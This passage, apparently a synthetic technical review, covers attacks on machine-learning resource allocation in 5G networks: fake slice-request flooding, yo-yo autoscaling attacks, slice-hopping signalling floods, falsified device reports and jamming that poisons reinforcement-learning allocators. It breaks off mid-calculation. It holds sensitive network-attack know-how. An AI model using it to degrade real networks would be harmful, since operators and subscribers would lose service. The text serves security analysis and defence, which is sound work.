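# Denial-of-service and unfair resource-use attacks on machine learning in mobile networks

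## Learned functions in a mobile network and the two kinds of attack

A mobile network connects phones, sensors and vehicles by radio to the internet and to one another. Its operator has a fixed amount of radio spectrum and pays for every base station, server and kilowatt-hour, so the network must allocate limited resources among devices many times a second. For a long time, engineers wrote the allocation rules by hand. With 5G (fifth-generation mobile technology), researchers began to propose machine learning for nearly all these decisions, and operators now run some of the resulting models in commercial service.

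An adversary who can influence such a model may cause denial of service by getting it to waste capacity until service fails. The adversary may also cause unfair resource use by taking more than a fair share or shifting burdens onto other people. Both harms predate machine learning. Hijacked devices, for example, can flood a network that contains no learned model. How much the learned model adds to the harm therefore has to be assessed separately for each attack.

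### One data session and the decisions along its way

When a phone (user equipment, or UE, in the standards) streams a video, it exchanges radio signals with a base station, called a gNodeB in 5G. Newer designs split the base station into a radio unit near the antenna, a distributed unit for fast signal processing, and a central unit that manages the connection, its quality of service and its encryption (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding O-RAN*). Base stations connect to the core network, which stores the subscriber database and runs the network's management functions as software (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020, *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens*). Some applications run on edge servers close to the cells to reduce delay.

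The video first reaches the scheduler, the base station function that divides the spectrum into resource blocks, which are small units of frequency and time, and assigns them slot by slot. Link adaptation then sets the rate for each transmission. A rate too high for the link causes errors and retransmissions, and one that is too low wastes blocks. Both the scheduler and link adaptation rely on channel-quality reports that the device itself sends.

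Other decisions take longer. The operator may run several network slices, which are logical networks with their own service guarantees on shared equipment, and an allocator divides the blocks among them. Traffic steering picks which cell serves the phone when several could. Power control and cell switching save electricity by lowering a cell's output or putting it to sleep when few people need it. Base stations use most of the electricity in a cellular network. In the data centres, an orchestrator starts and stops servers as load changes, and intrusion detection checks traffic for attacks. A learned model can do any of these jobs by mapping measurements to a decision in a way that nobody explicitly programmed.

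### The O-RAN controllers

Many of the published attacks assume a network that follows O-RAN, an open architecture in which different suppliers' radio equipment and applications work together. O-RAN adds two software platforms that collect measurements from the radio access network (RAN) and send back instructions, called RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). The non-real-time RIC works on time scales above one second and hosts applications called rApps. The near-real-time RIC works between 10 milliseconds and one second and hosts xApps. An rApp can train models or set policy, which the non-real-time RIC passes to the near-real-time RIC, and an xApp can change how base stations behave within that policy.

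The table below follows the overview by Polese and colleagues of which decision belongs to which loop.

| Decision | Main inputs | Devices affected | Time scale | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, models, slicing | Infrastructure statistics | Over 1,000 | Over 1 s | Non-real-time RIC |
| Load balancing, handover | Sessions and traffic at central units | Over 100 | 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time RIC |
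| Scheduling policy, slicing | Resource-block use, buffers | Over 100 | 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time RIC |
| Scheduling itself, beamforming | Resource-block use, channel estimates | About 10 | Under 10 ms | Base station |
| Modulation | Raw radio samples | 1 | Under 1 ms | Device or radio unit |

An xApp can therefore set the scheduler's policy, but it is too slow to allocate individual blocks. For the faster loops, researchers have proposed dApps, which run on or beside the base-station units. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision engines in network control, places dApps outside the standardised pair of controllers. The same review points out that collecting the data, sending it, computing a decision and carrying it out must all fit within one interval. This matters for attacks because a model that runs slowly can miss its slot even if its answer is right.

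The division of labour between the two controllers varies. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) assigns energy saving and long-term traffic management to the slower controller and traffic steering to the faster one, but Verizon steers traffic with rApps (see the deployment record below).

### Reinforcement learning in one example

Several of the attacked models use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a policy learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. For example, a base station might have ten resource blocks per interval to divide between two slices, one for video and one for sensors. Each block carries one packet, and any packet not sent within the interval is lost. The *state* is the number of packets waiting in each slice at the start of the interval, say eight for video and two for sensors. The *action* is the split of blocks between video and sensors, which can be 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8.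 The *reward* is minus the number of lost packets, so in this state the three splits earn 0, −3 and −6.

The policy starts out ignorant of these numbers. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the worth of each action $a$ in each state $s$ and corrects the estimate after every try:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\alpha$ the size of the correction and $\gamma$ the weight on the future. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, each estimate moves halfway towards the latest reward. After enough tries the estimates settle near 0, −3 and −6, and the policy picks 8/2. Deep RL replaces the list of estimates with a neural network, because a real mobile network has too many states to list.

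An adversary can attack the policy through its state or its reward. An attack on the state is called *evasion*, and it falsifies the model's input without changing the model. For example, if false reports swap the two queues, the policy picks 2/8, and six video packets are lost while six blocks stand idle. An attack on the reward is a form of *poisoning*, the corruption of what a model learns from. If a jammer destroys five of the eight video packets in two successive intervals, the estimate for 8/2 falls from 0 to −2.5 and then to −3.75, below the −3 of the equal split. The policy then picks 5/5 and keeps losing three packets an interval after the jamming stops. One undisturbed try of 8/2 would raise its estimate to about −1.9, and the policy would pick it again, so the length of the harm depends on how often the policy still tries actions other than the one with the highest estimate. A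 policy that no longer learns is immune to poisoning but still fully vulnerable to evasion.

### Denial of service and unfair use

The terms for the harms come from *Machine Learning Threatens 5G Security* (Suomalainen, Juhola and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at Nokia and the Finnish research centre VTT. It defines denial of service as misconfiguration, congestion or overload that makes network services unavailable. In one example, a misled load-balancing model sends all traffic to a single data centre, which runs out of resources while the others stand unused. In another, an orchestrator that moves software functions between servers at quiet hours to save energy may pack them onto a few servers until those are exhausted.

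The same survey defines unfair use of resources as stealing service or causing victims an extra burden or extra energy consumption. The example of theft is a model that routes only the adversary to an uncongested slice. The orchestrator can also mistakenly leave functions on half-empty servers at full power, which raises the electricity bill without interrupting anyone's service.

The two harms shade into each other. An attacker who captures nine-tenths of a cell's blocks has stolen service and has probably denied it to the neighbours as well. Total throughput may not fall at all, which is why studies of sharing often report the Jain fairness index alongside it:

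$$J = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)}$$

where $x_i$ is what user $i$ receives. Four users with equal shares give $J = 1$; if one of them takes everything, $J = 1/4$. The index cannot identify the winner, so a low value by itself is no proof of theft.

In their survey, Suomalainen and colleagues separate three further threats from these. *Denial of detection* prevents a model from signalling an event, an attack or a fault. The other two are leaks of company secrets and of customers' private data. None of the three is itself a resource attack, though a detector that fails to raise a signal may let one through. But a detector can also do harm by reacting too much. False evidence can lead it to quarantine innocent devices, which Suomalainen and colleagues count as unfair use, and injected false alarms can trigger repairs that take a service down.

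These cases are possibilities drawn from the survey's analysis of 21 proposed uses of machine learning in 5G. They show that the threats are plausible, but only experiments can determine how hard the attacks are and how much they harm the victim.

### Who can attack, and what each can touch

An attacker who is **an ordinary subscriber** has a valid account and full control of a device. The attacker chooses what the device reports about its channel, how much traffic it sends, and which services it requests and when, but cannot see the operator's models or other people's data. An attacker who controls many such devices has a botnet.

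**A jammer** needs only a transmitter, not an account. It cannot forge cryptographically protected messages, but it can disrupt transmissions and so change the measurements and rewards a model depends on. More information makes a jammer more efficient. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) studies one that exploits the analytics an O-RAN network provides to outside consumers through its Y1 interface.

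**An untrusted cell** may be a rogue base station or a genuine one that an intruder has taken over. Devices listen to broadcasts from nearby cells, some of which are unauthenticated, so a rogue station can feed false information to a self-organising network through the reports of uncompromised phones. Suomalainen and colleagues add that 5G's small cells put more equipment in places with little physical protection.

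**A third-party application** runs inside the operator's platform as an xApp or rApp. The near-real-time RIC keeps a shared database of measurements for all its xApps, which *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) describes as the Shared Data Layer. An application with more access than it needs could alter what the others read. This position is powerful but hard to reach, because the operator has to admit the application first, or the attacker has to break into one already admitted.

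**A supplier of data or models** can attack before the model enters service, for example by planting a backdoor, a fault that appears only on inputs the adversary knows. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

An intruder who controls the servers, or an employee with administrator's rights, can shut functions down directly and has little need to fool a model. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (Teppo, 2024), a talk by an Ericsson security architect, draws a corresponding distinction between threats to a model's environment, such as its servers, storage and software supply, and threats specific to machine learning, such as evasion and poisoning. A flood of traffic against the machine that hosts a model belongs to the first group, even though it stops the model from working.

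An attacker's position also limits what they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack the adversary knows the model's internals, while in a *black-box* attack they have access only to its inputs and outputs. An outsider can often work around this by training their own model for the same task, called a surrogate, and designing inputs to fool it, because inputs that fool one model frequently fool another. Outsiders to a mobile network may still struggle, because feedback is scarce and test attacks may give them away before the real one starts.

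### Two comparisons for every attack

Papers on these attacks usually compare a learned model under attack with the same model without the attack. This measures the damage but doesn't show whether learning caused it. A better test is to put a fixed rule in the same place, with the same inputs, and see whether it loses as much. In the example above, such a rule could divide the blocks in proportion to the reported queues. When the reports are false, this rule also splits the blocks 2/8 and loses the same six packets, so the loss comes from trusting the reports. Under jamming, the rule loses five packets in each jammed interval and none afterwards, so only the learned model's continuing loss of three packets per interval comes from learning.

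The other comparison is with a brute-force attack that uses the same transmitter power, number of devices or stream of requests. In the example, two intervals of jamming destroy ten packets whatever policy the base station uses. The poisoned policy then loses three more in every interval until it recovers. A jammer that poisons the policy therefore does much more damage than one that only jams if recovery takes an hour, but only slightly more if recovery takes two intervals. The comparison also has to count knowledge as a resource, because an attack with a weak radio signal may still need a copy of the operator's model.

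Usama and colleagues attacked a channel autoencoder, an experimental radio link in which neural networks replace the usual transmitter and receiver. Assuming the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, they found that a designed disturbance often caused more errors than conventional jamming. They then used the same disturbances against an RL-trained link, which they treated as a black box. The receiver's accuracy fell from 95% to nearly 80% during the attack and recovered once it stopped. Based on the small example, a system that keeps learning from fresh feedback should recover in this way. Neither link resembles the equipment operators use today. Neither test included a conventional receiver under the same designed signal, so the first comparison remains unresolved.

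### What operators run in 2025 and 2026

Link adaptation has the best public record. Ericsson's version was first field-tested at Bell Canada, in what TelecomTV's *Ericsson and Bell Canada successfully test AI-native link adaptation* presents as the first such test anywhere. In May 2026 Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live traffic in the United States, with up to 15% more downlink throughput than rule-based methods. On 26 November 2026 BT announced that the feature was in commercial use across the London network of EE, its mobile brand. Average download throughput there was 26% higher than with conventional link adaptation, according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*. These are the companies' own figures, and TelecomTalk's *How a Software Update Made EE's London 5G Downloads 26% Faster* notes that BT published no underlying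 speeds.

Two details of the London system matter for security. First, the model takes channel-state information and other data from the device, so any subscriber supplies some of its input. Second, the product is called AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation, but the published descriptions concern the choice of transmission rate. They do not describe a model that decides which device gets which blocks, the harder problem that most research on learned schedulers addresses. Nokia (2026) said in October 2026 that it and the chip maker NVIDIA were applying AI to scheduling and to the pairing of users who share an antenna array, but its evidence so far consists of laboratory measurements and early work in live networks, with a BT trial due in 2027.

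Learned control has also reached the slower loop. According to the company statement in Investing News Network's *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, Verizon has run rApps for traffic steering and antenna shaping in a live environment and planned to extend the controller nationwide in 2026. The antenna application ran in a closed loop around the clock. Such deployments are still unusual. TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson's Agentic rApp as a Service to the test* reports that an analyst at the research firm Omdia said in February 2026 that only a small number of suppliers had demonstrated production-level rApps on O-RAN interfaces. PRWeb's *AT&T, Aira Technologies, and Ericsson Show How Operator Intent Becomes Deployable rApps* (2026) describes third-party rApps written by generative AI, so far in a test environment modelled on AT&T's network.

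The use of AI to save energy in mobile networks is between trial and rollout. SoftBank in Japan has tested an AI system that puts base stations to sleep and intends to apply sleep mode at up to 24,000 sites, according to ZDNet Korea's *日소프트뱅크, AI로 기지국 전원 껐다 키며 에너지 소비 절감*. Vodafone UK cut the daily power consumption of 5G radio units by up to 33% at selected London sites, according to GSMA's *Ericsson – Vodafone UK, AI solutions for improved 5G energy efficiency*.

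Much of the attack literature assumes a learned xApp in the near-real-time RIC, but the commercial systems described here run either inside the base station or in the slower controller. O-RAN itself is in wide use. Rakuten Mobile in Japan serves 10.2 million subscribers from 350,000 cells, according to Broadband Breakfast's *8 Years After Its Founding at Mobile World Congress, Can Open RAN* (2026). But an open base station does not need a learned xApp to operate.

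Network slices are on sale, but there is no clear sign that a learned model allocates them. EE sells consumers a 5G slice called Fast Lane for busy periods, and TelecomTV's *EE enters the Fast Lane with commercial network slicing launch* describes the product without mentioning a learned allocator. BT has also bought a core function that assigns customers to slices by time, location, subscription and network load. Pearce (2026), in *MWC26*, reports Ericsson's claim that the function adjusts assignments in real time, but a fixed rule could also do this.

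On the public evidence, learned server scaling and learned intrusion detection are still mostly research. SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services* describes European projects that propose learned orchestration of computing and network resources for 6G. *AI/ML for 5G and Beyond Cybersecurity* (Pirbhulal, Abie and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on detecting traffic floods in the 5G core, and *XAInomaly* (2025) proposes a traffic-anomaly detector that would run as an xApp. Verizon plans to test and deploy an rApp called Cell Anomaly Detector, but its stated purpose is to improve performance and make operations more efficient, and a tool that finds badly performing cells will not necessarily recognise an attack.

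## Fake service requests and automatic scaling

A mobile network allocates capacity based on demand, but it usually cannot distinguish real requests from fake ones. An attacker can therefore send fake requests to use up resource blocks or make the operator pay for extra servers, even when the network is working correctly.

### A flood of fake slice requests

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates such an attack on an allocator that uses reinforcement learning. One base station has 11 resource blocks and receives requests from three devices. Each device sends a request every two slots on average, and a slot lasts 0.23 ms. A request specifies a minimum data rate, an amount of processing power, a lifetime, a deadline and a priority weight from 1 to 5. An admitted request keeps its blocks for its lifetime, which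 is 1 to 10 slots. Other requests wait until the allocator admits them or their deadlines pass.

Let $x_{ij}(t)$ be 1 if the allocator admits request $j$ of device $i$ in slot $t$, and 0 if it does not. The allocator tries to maximise the total weight of the requests it serves:

$$\max \sum_t \sum_{(i,j)\in A(t)} w_{ij}\,x_{ij}(t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(i,j)\in A(t)} F_{ij}\,x_{ij}(t) \le F(t)$$

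Here $A(t)$ is the set of requests awaiting a decision, $w_{ij}$ the weight of a request, $F_{ij}$ the number of blocks it needs and $F(t)$ the number of free blocks. The number of free blocks changes each slot as $F(t) = F(t-1) + F_r(t-1) - F_a(t-1)$, where $F_r$ is the number of blocks that finished requests release and $F_a$ the number that new ones take. Each admitted request must also get its minimum data rate and the processing power it needs, and the base station's processing power is limited. Because future requests are unknown, the allocator uses Q-learning, the method in the worked example above, to estimate the value of each admission given the free blocks and spare processing power.

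The attacker runs a second Q-learning policy. Its state is the number of free blocks, which the attacker estimates by listening to the spectrum. Its action is the number of blocks to request next, with zero meaning no request. Its reward is the number of fake requests that the base station serves. The attacker cannot observe the station's spare processing or transmission power, so it requests the minimum of both, and it always claims the top priority of 5. Shi and Sagduyu describe this policy as a surrogate of the allocator, although it learns only which request sizes the station serves.

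The simulation caps the attacker's request rate, because an attacker with no limit could flood the base station and the operator would notice. The policy may send a fake request only while its average rate so far is below the cap. The main experiment sets the cap at 0.5 requests per slot, the same rate as for an honest device. At that rate, one request in four is fake.

Each run lasted 10,000 slots, and Shi and Sagduyu counted the reward over the last 1,000. The reward from real requests was 1783 without an attack and 1630 when the fake requests were for random numbers of blocks. It fell to 614 when every fake request was for a single block, and to 523 under the learned attack. The real requests in the learned-attack run had a combined weight of 4594, so the base station served about 11% of them by weight, and it served 85% of the fake requests.

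Meanwhile the total reward from real and fake requests, which the allocator learns to maximise, rose from 1783 to 2593. An operator watching this total would conclude that the cell was performing 45% better than usual.

### The same flood against fixed rules

Shi and Sagduyu also ran the attack against three allocators that do not learn, so theirs is one of the few studies to make the first of the two comparisons set out above. The *myopic* allocator picks whichever requests earn the most weight in the current slot. The second serves requests in order of arrival, and the third serves them at random.

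| Allocator | Real reward, no attack | Real reward, attack | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1786 | 523 | 29% |
| Myopic | 1422 | 653 | 46% |
| First come, first served | 1416 | 429 | 30% |
| Random | 1318 | 483 | 37% |

The flood of fake requests severely harms all four allocation methods, so learning does not cause most of the damage. The RL allocator loses the largest share of its reward, but first come, first served loses nearly as large a share. Even under attack, the RL allocator gives real users more than first come, first served or random allocation does.

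The case against learning rests on the comparison with the myopic rule. The RL allocator beats that rule by 364 points without an attack but falls 130 points behind it under attack. Shi and Sagduyu attribute the reversal to the weight the RL allocator gives to future rewards. It has learned that high-priority requests keep arriving, so it tends to hold blocks back for them instead of giving the blocks to real requests of lower priority. Under attack, those high-priority requests are fake. The myopic rule doesn't have this problem because it never holds blocks back for later requests.

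The 130-point gap is probably real, but it would take repeated runs to be sure, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting and no measure of spread. In a separate set of runs, the reward without an attack falls from 1902 to 1783 when the base station goes from 10 blocks to 11. An extra block should not lower the reward, so chance alone can apparently move these results by a hundred points. The results under attack vary less, between 506 and 577 for 12 to 15 blocks.

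### Claimed priority against learned size

The attacker claims a priority for each fake request and learns what size to request, but learning the size matters little. An attacker that always requests one block cuts real reward to 614, doing 93% as much damage as the learned policy. These one-block requests must also have claimed a high priority, since about 500 of them earned 2155 points. Random sizes fail because many of the requests are too large for the free blocks, so the base station rejects them. The attacker needs requests small enough to fit, and it can work that out without machine learning.

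Priority matters much more. Requests that all claim the highest weight are easy to spot, so Shi and Sagduyu tested variants that spread the weights. With weights drawn uniformly from 1 to 5, real reward was 1161, so the attack lost about half of its effect. Another variant kept the overall distribution uniform but claimed high weights when many blocks were free and low weights when few were, which reduced real reward to 1008. Fakes that claimed only 4 or 5, again matched to the number of free blocks, reduced it to 677. These fakes would pass a check for only the maximum weight, but would be unlikely to pass one that compares the whole distribution with that of honest users.

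But these results are all for allocators that use priority. First come, first served and the random rule do not use it, and they still lost 70% and 63% of their real reward, respectively, solely because fake requests occupied blocks.

### Accounts, charges and limits

In the simulation, anyone can send a request, claim any priority and pay nothing. Commercial networks have stricter controls. According to Ericsson's *Network slicing security design and protection measures*, a dedicated function in the 5G core stores which slices a device can use. In *5G ONAP Anomaly Detection Projects*, Dodia, Yarter and colleagues describe how the core also authenticates the device and looks up the quality of service its subscription allows. If priority comes from the subscription, an attacker with a cheap account cannot claim a weight of 5.

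One of Shi and Sagduyu's attack variants happens to show how much damage such an attacker could still do. It raised the claimed weight by one after each success and lowered it by one after each failure, and most of its fake requests ended up with a weight of 1. The reward from real requests still fell by about a fifth, to 1417. Enforcing priorities would therefore remove most of the attack's effect, but not all of it.

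Authentication alone is less effective because it only establishes which account a request comes from, and the attacker may own that account or have hijacked someone else's phone. *Integrity Under Siege* (2025) examines another route, in which a rogue base station between the devices and the core manipulates slice allocation. Authenticating subscribers does not help much if the network does not check that base stations forward their requests faithfully.

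Charging subscribers for the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it, would deter attackers who pay their own bills. If an attacker used a botnet, the owners of the hijacked devices would be charged instead. Nobody has added a price to this simulation, so the size of the deterrent is unknown.

In the simulation, real reward fell by only 11% at 0.1 fake requests per slot and by 24% at 0.2, and the attack got no stronger beyond 0.7. A tight cap on each account's requests would therefore work against a single attacker, but honest devices in this cell send 0.5 requests per slot and would reach the cap first. An attacker could also evade the cap by sending 0.1 requests per slot from each of five accounts. Having many other users in the cell gives less protection than one might expect. With 50 honest devices, only about one request in 51 is fake, but real reward still falls to 54% of normal.

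That last figure is a reason for caution about the whole model. Shi and Sagduyu suggest that the allocator could run as an xApp in the near-real-time RIC, but the allocator makes a decision every 0.23 ms and that controller needs at least 10 ms. A request in the simulation lasts at most 2.3 ms, which is closer to one burst of data than to a customer's use of a slice. The study shows that small, high-priority fake requests crowd out real demand under several kinds of allocator, but its percentages are a poor guide to any network in service.

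### Servers that nobody needs

Radio capacity is fixed, so fake demand displaces real demand. Server capacity can grow, and there the operator may end up paying for the fake demand as well. An *autoscaler* starts servers when the load rises and stops them when it falls. Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications on clusters of machines, does this in its basic form with a simple rule. If $n$ copies of an application are running, and their average processor use is $U$ against a target of $U_{\text{target}}$, the new number of copies is

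$$n' = \left\lceil n \cdot \frac{U}{U_{\text{target}}} \right\rceil$$

If four copies of a service are running at 150% of their allotted processor time and the target is 50%, the autoscaler increases the number of copies to twelve. The formula gives the same result whether or not the load is genuine.

*DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015), a survey, describes how fake requests overload a server, the autoscaler adds capacity in response, and the customer's bill rises beyond the budget. Researchers call this *economic denial of sustainability*. The attacker tries to make the service too expensive to run, and an outage may follow when the money or the capacity runs out. *Cyber-Storms Come from Clouds* (2019) rejects switching off the autoscaler as a remedy, because the same flood of requests would then deny service directly.

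Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides (2017), in *DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms*, showed on Amazon's EC2 cloud that traffic sent in bursts can harm users despite autoscaling. For some years, the common view had been that autoscaling spared users because the extra machines absorbed the extra traffic. In the *yo-yo attack*, a burst forces the autoscaler to add machines, and users suffer until these are ready. The attacker then stops sending traffic, the victim pays for idle machines until the autoscaler removes them, and the next burst begins.

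Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, repeated the experiment with containers, which start much faster than virtual machines. This did not solve the problem, because containers run on virtual machines and a large burst of traffic needs many new virtual machines. In their test on Google's cloud, a new container was ready in under 30 seconds, but a new virtual machine took about two minutes. The experiment alternated 10 minutes of traffic at 20 times the normal load with 20 minutes of silence. The cluster grew from 4 machines to 32, and the number of containers rose to 120. Users saw slower responses while the cluster grew and some errors when machines shut down.

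Kubernetes adds capacity within minutes but waits about 5 minutes before it removes idle containers, and another 10 before it removes the machines that ran them. With these settings, an attacker who sends traffic for 10 of every 30 minutes makes the victim pay for extra machines for more than 20. Ben David and Bremler-Barr therefore found the yo-yo attack more cost-effective for the attacker than a constant flood of the same strength.

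The weakness is the delay in a fixed rule and does not involve a learned model. The usual adjustments only shift the harm between users and the operator. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes how Google's Autopilot waits before removing capacity and then removes it gradually, so the servers are still in place if the load returns. During a yo-yo attack, this would protect users but make the operator pay for the extra servers for longer. A ceiling on the number of servers limits what the operator pays but leaves users less protected.

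### Devices that move between slices

The mobile version of this attack needs hardly any user traffic. A device may subscribe to up to 16 slices, and each time it switches slices, the core has to authenticate and register it again and set up a new data session. If many devices switch at once, the messages this generates can overload the functions that handle them. Sathi and Murthy described this *distributed slice mobility attack* in 2020 and analysed its economic and performance damage in theory. Two groups have since built it in a laboratory.

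Dodia and colleagues, at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, connected 180 simulated devices to an open-source 5G core with six slices. About 50 of the devices were hostile. They surged onto one slice, stayed until the core had added capacity, scattered to random slices until the core had removed it, and then surged again. Two control-plane functions could scale: the access and mobility management function (AMF), which receives every device's request to connect, and the function that managed data sessions. Each gained a copy when processor use exceeded 60% and lost one when use fell below 50%.

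Fifty hostile devices triggered the scaling in the laboratory, but a commercial core network would need far more. Dodia and colleagues found the number by testing how many devices it took to force an expansion when each copy of a function could use no more than a tenth of one processor core. They also assumed that the attacker knows the scaling policy, and they did not measure the financial cost.

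*Inter-slice Defender* (Ayala Molina, Wehbe and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Concordia University and Ericsson, tested what happens when the core runs out of capacity. The testbed had four slices and 92 devices, of which the attacker controlled 28. The hostile devices all switched to a chosen slice in one version of the attack and to random slices in the other. In normal operation, the AMF's processor use peaked at about 50% of its allotment. Under attack, it reached 136% with random slices and 140% with a chosen slice. It could exceed 100% because the AMF could borrow idle capacity from other functions. The AMF crashed after 11 minutes with random slices and 9 minutes with a chosen slice, and each crash brought down the whole network.

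Together, the two testbeds support the point about switching the autoscaler off, since a core that cannot grow with the signalling load fails, while one that can grow costs the operator more to run. Ayala Molina and colleagues leave the economic damage in a larger core to future work, so the claim that slice hopping is expensive still rests mainly on the 2020 theory.

Slicing offers little protection here, because slices usually share an AMF. *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) warns of the same problem in general cloud computing, where, without quotas, one tenant of a Kubernetes cluster can monopolise the cluster's processors or memory, through an attack or by mistake. A quota on each slice's use of the control plane would at least keep one customer's hijacked sensors from cutting off all the other customers.

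Both groups trained neural networks to reproduce measurements of normal operation and raise an alarm when they reproduce new measurements badly. The detector built by Ayala Molina and colleagues caught every attack record in its tests, with a few false alarms, for an average F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 98.75%. However, the test data came from the same simulations as the data used to set the alarm threshold. The score also fell to 91% when 1% of the training data contained attacks, and to 85% when 5% did. An operator who trains on recordings from a live network cannot rule out that a few per cent of the data contain attacks.

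Detecting the attack is also easier than identifying the devices responsible. When Dodia and colleagues tried to identify individual devices, they wrongly flagged about 11% of the legitimate cases and missed about 14% of the malicious ones. If those rates held per device, their method would flag about 43 of the 50 attackers in their testbed, along with about 14 of the 130 legitimate devices.

The operator can ban a suspected device from the network, revoke its right to use the attacked slice, or slow down its data. Slowing the data leaves the control plane exposed, and a device without rights to a slice can still burden the AMF with requests. Dodia and colleagues therefore chose the ban and suggested making it short at first and longer for repeat offenders. With an 11% error rate, permanent bans would deny service to legitimate devices.

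### Autoscalers that learn

Neither the Kubernetes experiment nor the two slice-mobility testbeds included a learned autoscaler. Whether a learned autoscaler or load forecaster in a mobile core would do better or worse is an open question. Even in general cloud computing, machine learning has been used mostly for defence.

*SPARK* (2026) comes closest. It forecasts demand for a Kubernetes cluster from learned patterns and combines the forecast with a filter that inspects network traffic, so that the cluster grows only for traffic that looks legitimate. It reports a good balance of performance and security during sudden surges, but this result is for the forecaster and filter together and does not show how the forecaster would behave if hostile traffic got past the filter. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) leaves the scaling rule as it is and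 uses random forests, a type of learned classifier, to detect attacks. When the system detects one, it diverts the hostile requests to decoy servers that do not scale and cuts the maximum number of copies of the real service from five to one. This limits the bill, but genuine users have to share a single copy while the alarm lasts, and an attacker who can set off the alarm at will can easily slow the service down.

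Suppose bursts arrive every half hour for a week. A forecaster that has learned the pattern would probably start servers a few minutes before each burst, so users would no longer notice the attack. The operator would pay as much as before or slightly more. Once the attacker stopped, a threshold rule would add no servers because there would be no load, but the forecaster would keep preparing for bursts until newer data outweighed the old. This continuing expense would result from learning, like the poisoned policy's losses in the ten-block example. It might last an hour or a month, depending on how the forecaster is trained, and somebody should measure it.

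### Ordinary devices that mislead a model

The attacks described so far mostly exploit rules that respond to demand. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) asked whether ordinary subscribers could also mislead learned models without breaking into anything. Their *myopic* attacker (unrelated to the myopic allocator) has a rough idea of the model's inputs, perhaps from published papers, but never sees its output, and so can only guess which change in behaviour might do harm.

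No operator would lend its equipment for such tests, so Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt six published models from public data and altered the data in ways a hostile device could have. Five of the six models then performed worse. Four of those five bear directly on resources, and the other identifies types of radio signal.

In the clearest case of unfair use, a neural network divided the power of four base stations among 20 devices according to the positions that the devices reported. One hostile device pretended to be further from its base station than it was. The neural network gave it more power, which improved its *spectral efficiency* (the data carried per unit of spectrum) by about 3%, while that of other devices in the cell fell by between 3% and 20%.

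As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, the neural network gave the right answer for the positions it received. A conventional formula would presumably have done much the same with those inputs. The remedy is to verify the positions, which costs money and takes time. Apruzzese and colleagues compare this case with another group's earlier work on the same network, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the model moved some of the devices by a few centimetres and cut spectral efficiency by up to 60%. Such small movements should make almost no difference to the right allocation, so that failure was the learned model's. However, that attacker controlled all 20 devices in the system.

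Two further cases concern the channel quality that a device reports to its base station. In one, a model predicts channel quality from other measurements, and false values for received signal strength made it much less accurate. Extra packets or bytes alone had no effect. Training the model on manipulated examples and dropping the manipulated inputs both protected it, and each reduced accuracy by about 1% or less. But both defences require the operator to guess beforehand which input the attacker will choose.

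The other model learns continuously and predicts the next report from the last 30, with one report per second. The hostile device sent one false report a minute for ten minutes. This caused a considerable error to build up, particularly when the false reports gave the lowest possible quality, because each one stays in the model's input for 30 predictions and is also used to train it. A rule that used only the latest report would have been wrong for about a second each time, so learning prolongs the harm here. However, the false reports describe the attacker's own channel, so the direct loss is limited to the blocks the base station wastes on that device.

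The slicing case is harder to interpret. The model sorts traffic into active use, such as web browsing, and background activity, such as update checks, so the network can put active users on a better slice. The attacker owned six devices, about 5% of the total, and padded their traffic with extra packets and junk data. This made three of the devices much harder to classify but hardly affected the other three. When at least half of the attacker's traffic in the training data was padded, the retrained model also classified everyone else's traffic less accurately. Apruzzese and colleagues measured only how often the model was right and did not simulate the slices, so it is unclear how much capacity anyone would have lost. The traffic also came from a recording of a conventional computer network.

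None of the four cases includes a fixed rule for comparison, and the models are research prototypes. However, Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed several operators, who acknowledged that the attacks were feasible.

No attack on the sixth model succeeded. It also assigns slices, but it uses quantities such as the permitted packet delay, which the network sets. The only inputs subscribers could influence were the day and hour they connected, and no combination of the two changed any decision.

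## Jamming that misleads a learned slice allocator

A jammer that transmits on a resource block can make the base station's transmissions on it unreadable. An allocator that uses reinforcement learning also lowers its estimate of the failed action's value, so it may keep avoiding a usable block after the jammer stops transmitting, as in the ten-block example.

In researchers' own results, this aftereffect seems to have been small so far compared with the radio damage, although they often present it as the special danger of attacking a learned allocator.

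### One jammed slot in the value estimates

*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) sets the allocator's learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the weight on future rewards $\gamma$ to 0.95. An invented example with these values shows the effect of one jammed slot.

Suppose the allocator can serve a request on block A, which earns 3 points a slot, or on block B, which has slightly worse reception and earns 2.8 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the best estimate for the next slot at 60. The estimate for A then settles at $3 + 0.95 \times 60 = 60$ and the estimate for B at 59.8, so the allocator uses A. If a jammer hits A for one slot, the reward is 0 and the update gives

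$$60 + 0.1\,(0 + 0.95 \times 60 - 60) = 59.7$$

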